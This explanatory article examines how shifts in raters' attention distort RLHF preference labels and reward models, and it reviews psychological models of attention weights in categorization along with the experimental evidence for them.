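# Shifts in human attention as a source of noise in feedback data

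## What is a shift in a rater's attention, and why does it matter for feedback data?

Developers train language models partly on human judgments of the models' answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person, the rater, reads a prompt and two candidate answers and records which answer is better. Thousands of these choices make up a set of feedback data, which developers use to steer a model towards answers that people prefer. RLHF treats each choice as a measure of how good the two answers are. But a rater weighs several qualities at once, such as accuracy, length and tone, and how much each one counts can change from one question or rating form to the next. That change is a shift in the rater's attention, and it can flip the label (the recorded choice) even when both answers stay the same.

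### From a choice to a reward model

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can tell a better answer from a worse one more easily than they can write a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method by Lambert (2025), gives this difference as a main reason for collecting comparisons. Raters often reply on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight steps, which leaves no midpoint and so rules out ties, but still reduced each rating to A or B before training. The label is relative, so the winning answer may be wrong if the other one was worse.

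Training a language model takes scores for a great many new answers that no rater has read. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

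or, in an equivalent form,

log odds of choosing A over B = r(A) − r(B).

Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of 1 for A means raters choose it 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The scores then replace the raters' judgments while the language model trains.

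A second language model, called an AI judge, can also do the comparing instead of a human rater. Developers use AI judges partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, and an AI label costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data as the reverse. His description of human data depends on raters making errors independently of one another. A shift in attention that many raters share biases data that developers tend to think of as merely noisy.

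### Attributes, weights and one example

An attribute is a quality on which two answers can differ. An attention weight is a number that measures how much a difference on one attribute counts in a judgment. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, which multiplies an answer's score on each attribute by that attribute's weight and adds the results. The weights describe a rater's behaviour, and the rater need not know them or do any arithmetic. They are unrelated to the attention layers in a neural network. Psychologists who study categorization formalized such weights decades before people began rating chatbots.

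Suppose a rater compares two answers on accuracy and clarity only, each scored from 0 to 1.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

B wins when the weights are equal, but A wins by a slightly larger margin when most of the weight is on accuracy. Only the weights change between the two cases, while the answers and the rater's perception of them stay the same.

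If w is the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on clarity, A's lead over B is 0.8w − 0.5, which crosses zero at w = 0.625. Near that point, a tiny shift in w is enough to flip the label. If A were better on both attributes, no shift could flip the label as long as the weights stayed positive. The vulnerable pairs are therefore those where one answer is better on one quality and worse on another. Such pairs are probably common, because developers like to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, and two answers from the same source will often be close in overall quality.

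Suppose every 0.1 of difference between the totals adds 1 to the log odds of picking the higher-scoring answer. Then the rater picks B about 73 times in 100 under equal weights, and A about 80 times in 100 under the accuracy-heavy ones. If the two kinds of occasion are equally common, the rater picks A about 54 times in 100 overall. A reward model fitted to this mixture gives A a lead of 0.14 in log odds, which is close to a tie, although the rater had a clear preference on both kinds of occasion.

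### What a weight shift is not

The label is one letter, and other events can flip it too.

One is a plain slip, such as pressing the wrong button or skimming a paragraph. Slips have no preferred direction and no link to the context, and the same rater would probably correct them on a second showing. Repeated ratings give some idea of how slips compare with other kinds of instability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched a public dataset for cases where one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A change of weights is a poor explanation here, because a greeting contains very little to weigh. The researchers call this a "non-attitude", a rating with no opinion behind it. Another rater gave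 87 and 54 to a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model. That reply can be read as balanced or evasive, and the researchers suggest that the score depended on which reading the rater had in mind at the time. This case is much closer to a weight shift. They classed 25 of 44 such repeats as non-attitudes and 14 as the second kind, but these proportions are rough because they relied on judging whether the content offered any basis for an opinion.

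A shift in attention is different from a change in how the rater perceives an attribute. If the rater with equal weights notices an error in answer B on a second reading, B's accuracy, as the rater sees it, drops from 0.6 to 0.3. B's total drops to 0.60, and A wins with 0.65. The label flips as it did in the table, but the weights stay the same. Better fact-checking tools would help here but would not directly affect the weights. In an intermediate case, the rater cannot tell the difference between the answers at all, and the labels drift towards an even split. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats such weak preferences as possible signs of a hard comparison, although they are usually taken to mean that the rater is indifferent.

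Stable differences between people can produce the same pooled labels as a shift in one person's attention. If one rater always uses equal weights and another always uses 0.8 and 0.2, their pooled labels give the same 54 in 100 that a single alternating rater produced. Telling the two situations apart takes repeated judgments by known individuals under different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) similarly distinguish a rater's passing state from lasting traits in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, and they note that the datasets open to researchers often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater. Consistency checks also can't show whether raters interpret a criterion the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could pass every retest because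 each sticks to one reading.

A shift of attention is hardest to distinguish from a change in what the rater wants. Someone who has rated answers for months may come to care more about clarity, and may stand by that on reflection. Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts a rater's own preferences as an open question. Both kinds of change look identical in the arithmetic, where weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become equal. They differ in their effect on the deliberative reward, which is the score the rater would give after taking in all the relevant information under the intended criterion. That score changes if the rater wants something different, but stays the same if only the rater's attention has shifted and changed their quick choices.

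A rater's weights can also change for good reason while what they want stays the same. For example, a rater who consistently believes that accuracy matters most where a mistake could hurt someone might put a weight of 0.8 on accuracy for a question about drug doses and 0.5 for a birthday toast.

### Why shared shifts do not average out

The usual remedy for noisy labels is more labels. It works when errors are independent and fall as often on one side as on the other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out what happens when they don't. Their worry is raters under strain, for instance people who spend their days reading distressing material, but the arithmetic holds for any push in a common direction. Let p be the chance that a rater chooses A when the shift is absent, d the change in that chance when it is present, and f the fraction of labels given under it. The chance of A in the pooled data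 is then

p + f × d

and the number of labels appears nowhere in it. If a fifth of the labels come from shifted conditions and the shift is worth 0.15, an even split turns into 0.53. A reward model that fits this exactly gives A a lead of log(0.53/0.47), about 0.12, that it would not otherwise have had. Collecting ten times as many labels would only pin down the 0.53 more precisely.

A lead of 0.12 is small on a single pair, but it matters because the same effect can recur across a whole class of prompts and because the next stage of training optimizes for high scores. In an idealized version of that stage, the extra lead multiplies the odds that the language model produces A instead of B by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

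Correlation between raters is a separate problem, because it makes a shift harder to detect without making it any larger. People who share an employer, a set of instructions and a schedule tend to answer alike, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand strangers would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case with clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster. The standard correction from survey statistics divides the 1,000 raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The standard error on an even split then grows from about 1.6 percentage points to about 7, so a three-point shift would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. These figures are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters of AI answers, and the idea that strain moves their preferences at all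 is still a hypothesis.

Still, the way companies buy feedback gives some reason to expect raters' attention to shift together. In Lambert's account, the buyer and a data vendor first agree on detailed written instructions, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a small contract. If the buyer rewords an instruction between two batches, every rater gets the new wording at about the same time. An AI judge is the extreme case, because a single model with the same tendencies produces every label.

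Unstable ratings may also lean in one direction. In a dataset where people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Part of this gap may arise because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a model of symmetric noise around a common average does not fit the gap well.

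### Three ways to treat a shift

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists "systematic human error" as a problem for researchers to work on. The relevant part of its agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists limited attention and cognitive biases among the sources of error in training signals. Its questions include whether developers should give more weight to labels that raters are confident about, and whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth collecting fewer labels. The agenda assumes that each output has a quality that is knowable in principle. On that assumption, a label that departs from this quality is a mistake.

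Other work from the institute leaves more room for context. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision, starting with "biased and context-sensitive judgement". The others are contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of verifying work that takes expertise to check. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and an overlapping group of colleagues describe human values as themselves dependent on context. They also warn that context effects, such as a preference between two options that changes when an irrelevant third one appears, contaminate the feedback used in training. Both statements can be true, but they call for different responses, because if values depend on context, some of context's influence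 on a label should be kept.

A developer can model a shift, correct for it, or inherit it. Modeling it means representing the weights as a function of context, so that the accurate answer A scores higher when the question is about drug doses and the clear answer B scores higher when it is about a toast. Correcting for it means removing its effect. For example, if accuracy gained weight only because the rating form listed it first, the developer would want the labels that raters would have given if the order had not affected them. Inheriting it means training on the labels unchanged.

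If nobody decides how to handle shifts in attention, the reward model inherits them, but not all in the same way. The standard reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so it can learn weights that vary with the prompt even if nobody planned for it. It has no input for the form's layout, the hour of the day or the rater's fatigue, so their effects on the labels go into the score as if they were part of the answer's quality.

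## How do models of categorization represent attention to dimensions?

Psychologists study categorization using much simpler judgments than comparing two chatbot answers. In a typical experiment, a person sees a coloured shape or a schematic face, guesses which of two groups it belongs to, then learns the right answer. After enough trials, the person can also sort new items. The items differ on a few qualities, such as colour or size, which this literature calls dimensions rather than attributes. Because the experimenter decides which dimensions separate the groups, researchers can use a model to specify how much each dimension should count, and study what changes that number.

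### The context model

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people sort a new item by recalling old ones that resemble it. Their model stores each training item with its category and uses no summary or rule. The "context" in the name is everything that accompanies a feature, including the item's other features. In a blue circle, for example, blue is part of the context for the circular shape.

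Each dimension has a similarity parameter between 0 and 1. A dimension contributes a factor of 1 if two items match on it, or its similarity parameter if they differ. The items' overall similarity is the product of these factors. The chance of answering "A" is the new item's summed similarity to the stored A items, divided by its summed similarity to all stored items.

Medin and Schaffer give an example with six stored items that vary in colour, form, size and position, each coded 1 or 0. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The new item is 0101. If every similarity parameter is 0.3, the new item's similarities to the three A items are 0.09, 0.027 and 0.3, and its similarity to each B item is 0.09. The chance of A is therefore 0.417/0.687, or 61%. A model that added up the evidence from the four dimensions with equal weights would give 50%,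 because two of the new item's values are more common in A and two in B. The context model favours A because it gives one close match more weight than several moderate ones, and the stored A item 0001 differs from the new item only in form.

Attention to a dimension lowers its parameter, so a difference on that dimension reduces overall similarity more. Suppose, for illustration, that the attended dimension has a parameter of 0.05 and the other three have 0.6. A person attending to position then answers A 70% of the time and a person attending to colour 46% of the time, although both have the same six items in memory.

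Multiplication also lets one difference outweigh many similarities. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which people don't categorize as human even though it looks human in most respects.

The parameter depends on more than attention, which makes attention hard to isolate. It is higher for yellow and orange than for yellow and blue, because the first two colours look more alike. It also falls with attention and rises as memory fades. Medin and Schaffer could not say whether the rise over a delay came from lost detail or from a forgotten strategy of attending to certain dimensions. Similarly, the parameter would change whether a rater noticed an error in an answer on second reading or began to care more about errors.

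### The generalized context model

Robert Nosofsky's 1986 generalized context model represents perception by placing each item at a point in a psychological space, where items that look alike to the person are close together. Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, compares the usual way of building such a space to working out the relative positions of towns from the distances between them. The distances between items come from similarity ratings or from how often people confuse two items. The model represents attention with a separate set of weights.

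The model has three steps. First, it measures the distance between the new item x and each stored example y:

d(x, y) = c [ Σ w_k |x_k − y_k|^r ]^(1/r)

Here x_k and y_k are the positions of the two items on dimension k, and w_k is the attention weight on that dimension. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The constant c sets how sharply the person tells items apart overall. The exponent r is usually 1 for dimensions that people can easily attend to one at a time, such as size and angle, and 2 for dimensions that they find hard to attend to separately, such as the hue and saturation of a colour.

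Second, the model turns distance into similarity:

s(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y))

An identical example has a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards zero as distance grows. Third, the model compares the categories:

P(A) = (summed similarity of x to the A examples) / (summed similarity of x to all examples)

A larger weight stretches the space along its dimension, moving items that differ on that dimension farther apart. A smaller weight shrinks the space, and a weight of zero makes items that differ only on that dimension indistinguishable. Because the weights add up to 1, stretching one dimension means shrinking at least one other, a constraint the context model doesn't have.

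When r = 1, the generalized model multiplies similarities across dimensions, as the older model does. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each dimension contributes a factor exp(−c w_k |x_k − y_k|), as *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* notes, crediting Nosofsky. With c = 4 and a difference of 1, this factor is 0.67 at a weight of 0.1, 0.14 at 0.5, and 0.03 at 0.9.

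### A shift of weights, worked through

In an example with r = 1 and c = 4, one A is stored at (0, 0) and one B at (1, 1). A new item at (0.2, 0.9) resembles A on the first dimension and B on the second.

| | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to A | 4 × (0.10 + 0.45) = 2.20 | 4 × (0.18 + 0.09) = 1.08 |
| Distance to B | 4 × (0.40 + 0.05) = 1.80 | 4 × (0.72 + 0.01) = 2.92 |
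| Similarity to A | 0.111 | 0.340 |
| Similarity to B | 0.165 | 0.054 |
| Chance of answering A | 0.40 | 0.86 |

The preferred answer flips, as it did for the rater choosing between an accurate answer and a clear one, and the algebra shows why the two cases are alike. With one example per category, the log odds of answering A are the distance to B minus the distance to A:

log odds of A = c Σ w_k (|x_k − b_k| − |x_k − a_k|) = 4 (0.6 w₁ − 0.8 w₂)

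where a_k and b_k are the positions of the stored A and B. Each bracket says how much closer the item is to A than to B on one dimension, and the weights multiply the brackets and add them up. Since w₂ = 1 − w₁, the log odds are 5.6 w₁ − 3.2, a straight line that crosses zero at w₁ = 0.57. For the rater, the log odds of choosing the accurate answer were also a straight line in the weight, 8w − 5. So in this simple case, a model of sorting and a weighted-sum model of preference have the same form.

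The constant c multiplies the whole line. Halving it moves every choice closer to an even split but can't turn a preference for B into a preference for A, whereas changing the weights can. In theory, then, a rater who is tired and less discriminating on every dimension differs from one whose attention has moved from one dimension to another.

The model does not always behave like a weighted sum. When r = 1, moving an item further out on a dimension where it already lies beyond both stored examples does not change the log odds, because its distances to A and B grow by the same amount. In a weighted sum, by contrast, more accuracy always raises the score. With several examples per category, the log odds are the logarithm of a ratio of sums, which is generally not linear in the weights.

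### Which weights should a learner have?

Nosofsky proposed that people who learn a set of categories move towards the weights that best separate them, meaning the weights that produce the most correct answers. Take four items at the corners of a square and two ways of sorting them. One puts the two left corners in category A and the two right corners in B, so only the horizontal dimension matters. The other is what logicians call exclusive-or: opposite corners share a category, and neither dimension is any use without the other. The formulas above, with c = 4, give these rates of correct answers:

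| | Horizontal 0.5, vertical 0.5 | Horizontal 0.9, vertical 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left against right | 88% | 97% |
| Exclusive-or | 79% | 59% |

The same redistribution of attention improves performance in one task and considerably harms it in the other. On this proposal, attention shifts because a new task changes how the dimensions relate to the correct answers.

Some tasks can be learned equally well with different attention weights. In the worked example with one A at (0, 0) and one B at (1, 1), both dimensions separate the categories perfectly, and a learner gets the two training items right 98% of the time under any weights that add up to 1. Two learners could finish training with very different weights, and the difference would only show when they classified an item like (0.2, 0.9). Similarly, a company could train raters on practice pairs in which the better answer is always more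 accurate, clearer and more polite. This practice would not teach raters how to trade these qualities off, which they need to know to judge a close pair.

The proposal specifies what the weights should end up being but doesn't explain how they reach those values. The generalized context model has no learning mechanism. Weichart, Galdo and colleagues (2022) point out in *As Within, so Without, as Above, so Below* that researchers typically fit the model's weights separately to each block of an experiment and infer afterwards that learning took place.

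### ALCOVE: weights that follow errors

Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, supplied such a mechanism. ALCOVE, whose full version appeared in 1992, is a small neural network built on the generalized context model. It has one input for each dimension, one unit for each training example and one output for each category. An attention strength α_i multiplies differences on dimension i. With the usual settings, the unit for example j has an activation equal to its similarity to the current item:

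a_j = exp(−c Σ α_i |h_ji − x_i|)

where h_ji is the example's position on dimension i and x_i is the item's. A second set of numbers, the association weights, links each example to each category. The output for a category is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its association weight. To predict a choice, ALCOVE takes the exponential of each output, after scaling, and divides it by the total for all categories.

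After the correct answer appears, ALCOVE changes both sets of numbers in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, a procedure called gradient descent. For attention, this works out as

change in α_i = −(learning rate) × Σ_j e_j a_j c |h_ji − x_i|

The term e_j is the sum over categories of each output's error (target minus output) times the association weight from example j to that category. It is positive when more activation from example j would have reduced the error, and negative when less would have.

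For example, one step on the left-against-right task might present the bottom-left corner, a member of A. Both attention strengths are 0.5, c is 4, and each example has an association of 0.5 with its own category and zero with the other. The output is 0.57 for A, where the target is 1, and 0.08 for B, where the target is 0. The top-left example also belongs to A, but its vertical distance from the item keeps its activation low, so attention to the vertical dimension should fall. The two right-hand examples raise the output for B, so attention to the horizontal dimension should rise to increase their distance from the item. Under the formula, attention to the vertical dimension falls by 0.114 times the learning rate, and attention to the horizontal dimension rises by 0.024 times the learning rate.

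In ALCOVE, the attention strengths need not add up to a fixed total, so a person can attend less to one dimension without attending more to another by the same amount.

In Kruschke's ALCOVE model, an error signal shifts attention, but it takes time to work. In one simulation, most items follow a rule on a single dimension, but two exceptions appear four times as often as any rule-following item. ALCOVE does better on the exceptions at first, because their associations grow faster with repetition. Attention moves away from the irrelevant dimension only once there are associations for the error signal to act on. ALCOVE then does better on the rule-following items than on the exceptions. By this account, a person would use different attention weights an hour into such a task than at the start, even if the instructions stayed the same.

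Attention in ALCOVE can stretch the space along a dimension but not along a diagonal, so the model can't attend directly to a combination such as "size minus angle". Kruschke considers this a merit, since people tend to take longer to learn categories with a diagonal boundary.

ALCOVE is harder to apply to rating because its error signal comes from a correct answer, which someone comparing two chatbot answers often won't see. Raters' attention could shift as ALCOVE describes while a company trains and tests them, or when a supervisor returns their work with corrections. Between corrections, the model's attention strengths would not change.

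### SUSTAIN: weights that follow regularities

In 2004, Love, Medin and Gureckis described SUSTAIN, a model whose attention weights can change even when it isn't given correct answers. SUSTAIN stores clusters of similar items instead of every item. It starts with one cluster and adds another when it makes a wrong prediction. For example, if the existing clusters hold small birds and four-legged mammals, SUSTAIN predicts that a bat is a bird. After feedback that the bat is a mammal, it creates a new cluster centred on the bat. Without feedback, it adds a cluster when an item is too different from all the existing clusters.

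Wills describes two older ideas as special cases of cluster models. A model with one cluster per training item is an exemplar model like Nosofsky's, and a model with one cluster per category is a prototype model, which compares each item with the category's typical member. Love and colleagues use spoons to explain why one prototype per category may not be enough. Spoons tend to be either large and wooden or small and steel, so an average spoon would resemble neither kind.

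In SUSTAIN, attention to a dimension is its tuning, written τ_i here. The activation of a cluster is a weighted average of how well it matches the item on each dimension:

activation = Σ τ_i^g exp(−τ_i μ_i) / Σ τ_i^g

where μ_i is the mismatch on dimension i, from 0 to 1, and g sets how strongly the well-tuned dimensions dominate. The most active cluster wins and alone determines the response. It also updates the tunings:

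change in τ_i = (learning rate) × exp(−τ_i μ_i) (1 − τ_i μ_i)

Every tuning starts at 1. If items always match the winning cluster perfectly on a dimension, that dimension's tuning rises by the full learning rate each time. If two values of a dimension are equally common within the cluster, the mismatch is always about 0.5, and the tuning levels off at 2. Over time, SUSTAIN therefore gives more attention to the dimensions on which a cluster's members agree.

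This formula does not include error. Errors still matter indirectly, because they create clusters and so determine which regularities there are to find. But a person who sorted items all day with no correct answers to learn from could still end the day with different attention weights. If raters work like this, a long batch of similar answers might shift their attention even when nobody comments on their work. That is a reasonable guess based on the model, though it was designed to explain categorization, not judgments of quality.

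Love and colleagues also tie the representation to the question the learner has to answer. In some trials the learner sees an item's features and predicts its category, and in others the learner sees the category and predicts a missing feature. Both kinds of trial provide the same information once the answer appears, but they produce errors at different points, so SUSTAIN can form different clusters. The response format alone can therefore change what people learn.

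### Attention that changes during one judgment

The models so far apply one set of weights to a whole item at once, but a person reading two long answers takes in one part after another and may stop early.

Koen Lamberts extended the generalized context model to judgments under time pressure. Each dimension in this extended model has two numbers. Its utility is the attention weight from before. Its inclusion rate, written q_k, depends on how much the dimension stands out physically. The chance that the dimension has entered the comparison by time t is

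1 − exp(−q_k t)

and a dimension that has not yet entered contributes nothing to the distance.

In the earlier example of the item at (0.2, 0.9), if the first dimension has a utility of 0.7 and the second 0.3, the chance of answering A is 67% when both dimensions are included. Suppose the second dimension is ten times as conspicuous, with inclusion rates of 0.002 per millisecond for the first and 0.02 for the second. After 50 milliseconds, the second dimension has a 63% chance of being in the comparison and the first only 10%. Averaged over the possible combinations of included dimensions, the chance of answering A is 39%. After a full second it is 62%. The utilities are the same at both times, so two people who agree on how much each dimension matters can prefer different answers because one responds sooner.

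In *Fast categorization of stimuli with multivalued dimensions*, Lamberts and Brockdorff (1997) applied the model to semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line. They estimated that when people had to respond within 400 milliseconds, there was only a 22% chance that both dimensions had entered the comparison. In Lamberts's earlier experiments with drawn faces, people's preferred category for some items reversed under a short deadline, as in the calculation above.

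These times are fractions of a second, while rating an answer takes minutes, so the numbers won't transfer, but the distinction between utility and conspicuousness might. A rater can see an answer's length at a glance but not its factual accuracy, so a rater with a quota could plausibly notice length before accuracy.

Lamberts's model has no strategy in it. Dimensions enter at random times, and given long enough, they all enter. Braunlich and Love (2021), in *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning*, treat looking as a decision with a price. In their model, Sampling Emergent Attention (SEA), a person checks a dimension when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

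gain from checking i = (expected payoff after checking i, less the cost) − (expected payoff from choosing now)

Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and a person is 70% sure that the answer is A. Choosing A now would earn 70 points on average. Checking one more dimension is equally likely to raise the person's confidence in A to 95% or lower it to 45%. In the second case, the person would switch to B and be right 55% of the time. Checking would therefore raise the average to 75 points, a gain of 5. If checking means losing 2 points, it is worth doing, but if it means losing 10, the person should choose A without checking. If a correct answer earned 1,000 points instead, the average gain would be 50 points, and checking would be worth doing even if it meant losing 10.

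A rater may scrutinize accuracy for a question about drug doses and skim it for a birthday toast without having two sets of attention weights. If the rater always wants to be right and checking always takes the same effort, the rater will check more carefully when a mistake matters more. A dimension that the rater never checks has an effective weight of zero.

The expected gain from checking a dimension also depends on what the person has already seen. Planning only one step ahead can fail. In the exclusive-or task, knowing one dimension leaves the odds at 50–50, so checking it seems to have no benefit, but checking both guarantees 100 points minus the points deducted for the two checks. SEA can plan several steps ahead, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

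The sampling strategy can be very efficient. Braunlich and Love simulated a task with 99 random dimensions and one that predicted the category perfectly. Because SEA incurs a penalty for each dimension it samples, it sampled five or fewer per trial, yet it still found the useful one quickly. But a person who decides early that a dimension is useless may stop looking at it and never find out otherwise. A learner with a strong sampling penalty may settle on one weak clue and miss a better one. For a rater, the weak clue could be answer length. To prevent this, SEA can include a bonus for checking neglected dimensions.

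Weichart and colleagues propose an alternative that involves less calculation, the adaptive attention representation model (AARM). Between trials, it changes its attention weights in response to feedback, much as ALCOVE does. Within a trial, it looks at the dimension with the largest weight, adds that dimension's value to a partial representation of the item, compares the representation with stored examples, and updates the weights before looking again. It has no explicit penalties for looking at dimensions. Attention also has to accumulate on a value before it registers, whereas in SEA a single look is enough.

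An experiment by Blair and colleagues shows why the weights might need to change within a trial. The angle of a green square indicated whether an orange triangle or a purple cross was relevant on that trial. With practice, people looked at the square first, then at the relevant shape, and ignored the other. A single set of weights for the whole task would have to weight the triangle and the cross equally, even though each person gave one of them almost no weight on any particular trial.

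Selective looking can also cause problems later. In the generalized context model, stored examples are complete, so a person can shift attention to a new dimension and use old memories straight away. But people may not remember a dimension they never looked at. Weichart, Unger and colleagues extend the model to cover such consequences. They note that children, who sample more broadly, often remember details that more selective adults miss, and that the adults' selectivity can hurt them when the task changes unexpectedly. A rater who has ignored citations for a month may therefore be unable to weigh them well as soon as the instructions change.

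### What makes the weights move

The models differ in what causes a shift in attention, and in whether a shift can happen without correct answers or in the middle of a judgment.

| Model | Cause of a shift | Possible without correct answers? | Possible within one judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context model | The learner tests a new hypothesis about what matters | Left open | No |
| Generalized context model | A new task, with different dimensions separating the categories | Left open | No |
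| ALCOVE | Error after feedback | No | No |
| SUSTAIN | Consistent matches within clusters | Yes | No |
| Lamberts's extended model | Time available and conspicuousness of each dimension | Yes | Yes |
| SEA | Expected gain from looking, less its cost | Yes, if stakes or costs change | Yes |
| AARM | Feedback between trials, the item's own values within them | Only within a trial | Yes |

Several of these causes could affect the same rater in one working day. The differences matter to a developer because labels that look identical can need different remedies depending on their cause. For example, a rater might repeatedly prefer the clearer of two answers when the other is more accurate. If the rater learned the wrong weights, corrected examples should help, as in ALCOVE. If the rater ran out of time before considering accuracy, a longer deadline should help. If checking facts wasn't worth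 the effort, SEA implies that a good search tool would increase the influence of accuracy by making checking easier, even if nobody told the rater to care more about accuracy.

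## How well do experiments support attention weights in categorization?

Researchers can't observe an attention weight directly, so they usually infer it by finding the value that brings a model's predictions closest to people's answers. But adding an adjustable number to a model nearly always improves its fit. The most informative experiments therefore use models with few other adjustable numbers, or compare the fitted weights with a separate measurement, such as where people look.

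### One map of the stimuli, several tasks

If people perceive shapes in the same way whatever the task, a researcher can map the shapes using one task and then predict people's answers in other tasks by changing little more than the attention weights. Nosofsky tried this in 1986 with two people, who each completed more than 12,000 trials. To fit their answers, he had to assume that they had added the unlabelled test items to their memories of each category, which made the model more flexible.

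In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky (1989) avoided that assumption by using large groups and showing each test item only twice. The stimuli were 16 semicircles that combined four sizes with four angles of a line inside. One group saw each shape for 150 milliseconds and reported its size and angle. Their mistakes provided the map, the psychological space of the generalized context model.

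Four other groups learned to sort the same shapes into two categories. Only size mattered in one task, and only angle in another. In the criss-cross task, an exclusive-or problem, one category contained small shapes at high angles and large shapes at low angles. In the diagonal task, a slanted line across the map separated the categories. For each task, Nosofsky kept the map fixed and fitted three numbers to the 16 response rates: the weight on angle, the overall sensitivity and a bias towards one response.

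| Task | Fitted weight on angle | Variance explained with this weight | Variance explained with the weight fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.10 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Angle | 0.98 | 99.6% | 86.4% |
| Criss-cross | 0.80 | 95.2% | 83.1% |
| Diagonal | 0.81 | 98.4% | 85.0% |

In the angle task, for example, one test item had an angle typical of category 1 but overall looked most like a shape from category 2. With equal weights, the model predicts that people will put it in category 1 only 18% of the time. With the fitted weight, the model predicts 56%, and people put it there 57% of the time.

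Each person did only one task, so these results show that different tasks produce different weights, but not that one person's weights change when the task does. Nosofsky also analysed only the people who performed well, which excluded half of those who tried the angle task. Anyone who never learned to concentrate on angle was probably excluded, so the weight of 0.98 describes successful learners.

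The weights also depend on the spacing of the map, because the data can't separate the two. Nosofsky therefore set both weights to 0.5 for the group that reported size and angle. In the resulting map, the largest and smallest shapes are about 2.6 units apart, but the highest and lowest angles are only about 1.8 apart. The weight of 0.80 in the criss-cross task may therefore partly compensate for the wider spacing of sizes, rather than show that people neglected size. Nosofsky suggests that the group that reported both may have focused on size because they always reported it first. He didn't test this, but if he is right, the order of questions on a response form was enough to shift attention.

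### Six problems with the same eight items

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published a study of how hard people find different ways of sorting the same eight items. The items varied on three dimensions with two values each, such as square or triangle, black or white, and large or small. Eight items can be split into two labelled groups of four in 70 ways, but these reduce to six types of problem if we ignore which dimension plays which role.

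The most informative comparison is between Type II, an exclusive-or problem on two dimensions, and Types III to V, in which one dimension predicts the category with some exceptions. In Type II, each item shares its category with only one of the three items most similar to it, compared with an average of one and a half in Types III and IV. A learner who relies on overall similarity should therefore find Type II harder. But a learner who can ignore the irrelevant third dimension has only four combinations to learn.

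Only six people took part in the original study. *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated it with 120 students, each of whom learned two problems.

| Problem | What determines the category | Average errors over 400 trials | Average trials to mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | One dimension | 1.0% | 44 |
| Type II | Two dimensions in combination | 3.2% | 85 |
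| Type III | One dimension, with exceptions | 6.1% | 122 |
| Type IV | One dimension, with exceptions | 6.5% | 127 |
| Type V | One dimension, with exceptions | 7.5% | 134 |
| Type VI | All three dimensions equally | 14.3% | Over 190 |

The error rates count everyone who had mastered a problem as making no further mistakes. As in 1961, people learned Type II faster than Types III to V.

The researchers then fitted several models to the learning curves. ALCOVE, with the same four adjustable numbers for all six problems, explained 95.5% of the variance. When they switched off only its attention learning, the figure dropped to 85.3%, and ALCOVE wrongly predicted that Type II would be harder than Types III and IV. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because it isolates what attention learning contributes.

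Rival models did about as well as ALCOVE without attention learning. The configural-cue model, which associates categories directly with features and combinations of features, such as "large and black", explained 87.5% of the variance. Anderson's rational model, which groups similar items into clusters, explained 86.8%.

The researchers also built a version of the configural-cue model that could learn which dimensions to attend to, but it explained only 84.5%. It predicted that people would learn Type III almost as fast as Type II, because it used every clue with any value, including single features that were right three times out of four. Nosofsky and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on fewer clues. If so, the results support a limited capacity for attention specifically, rather than any mechanism that favours useful information.

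The fits used curves averaged over 40 people per problem. If individuals switched suddenly at different times, the average could still be smooth, so the good fit doesn't show that each person's weights moved gradually.

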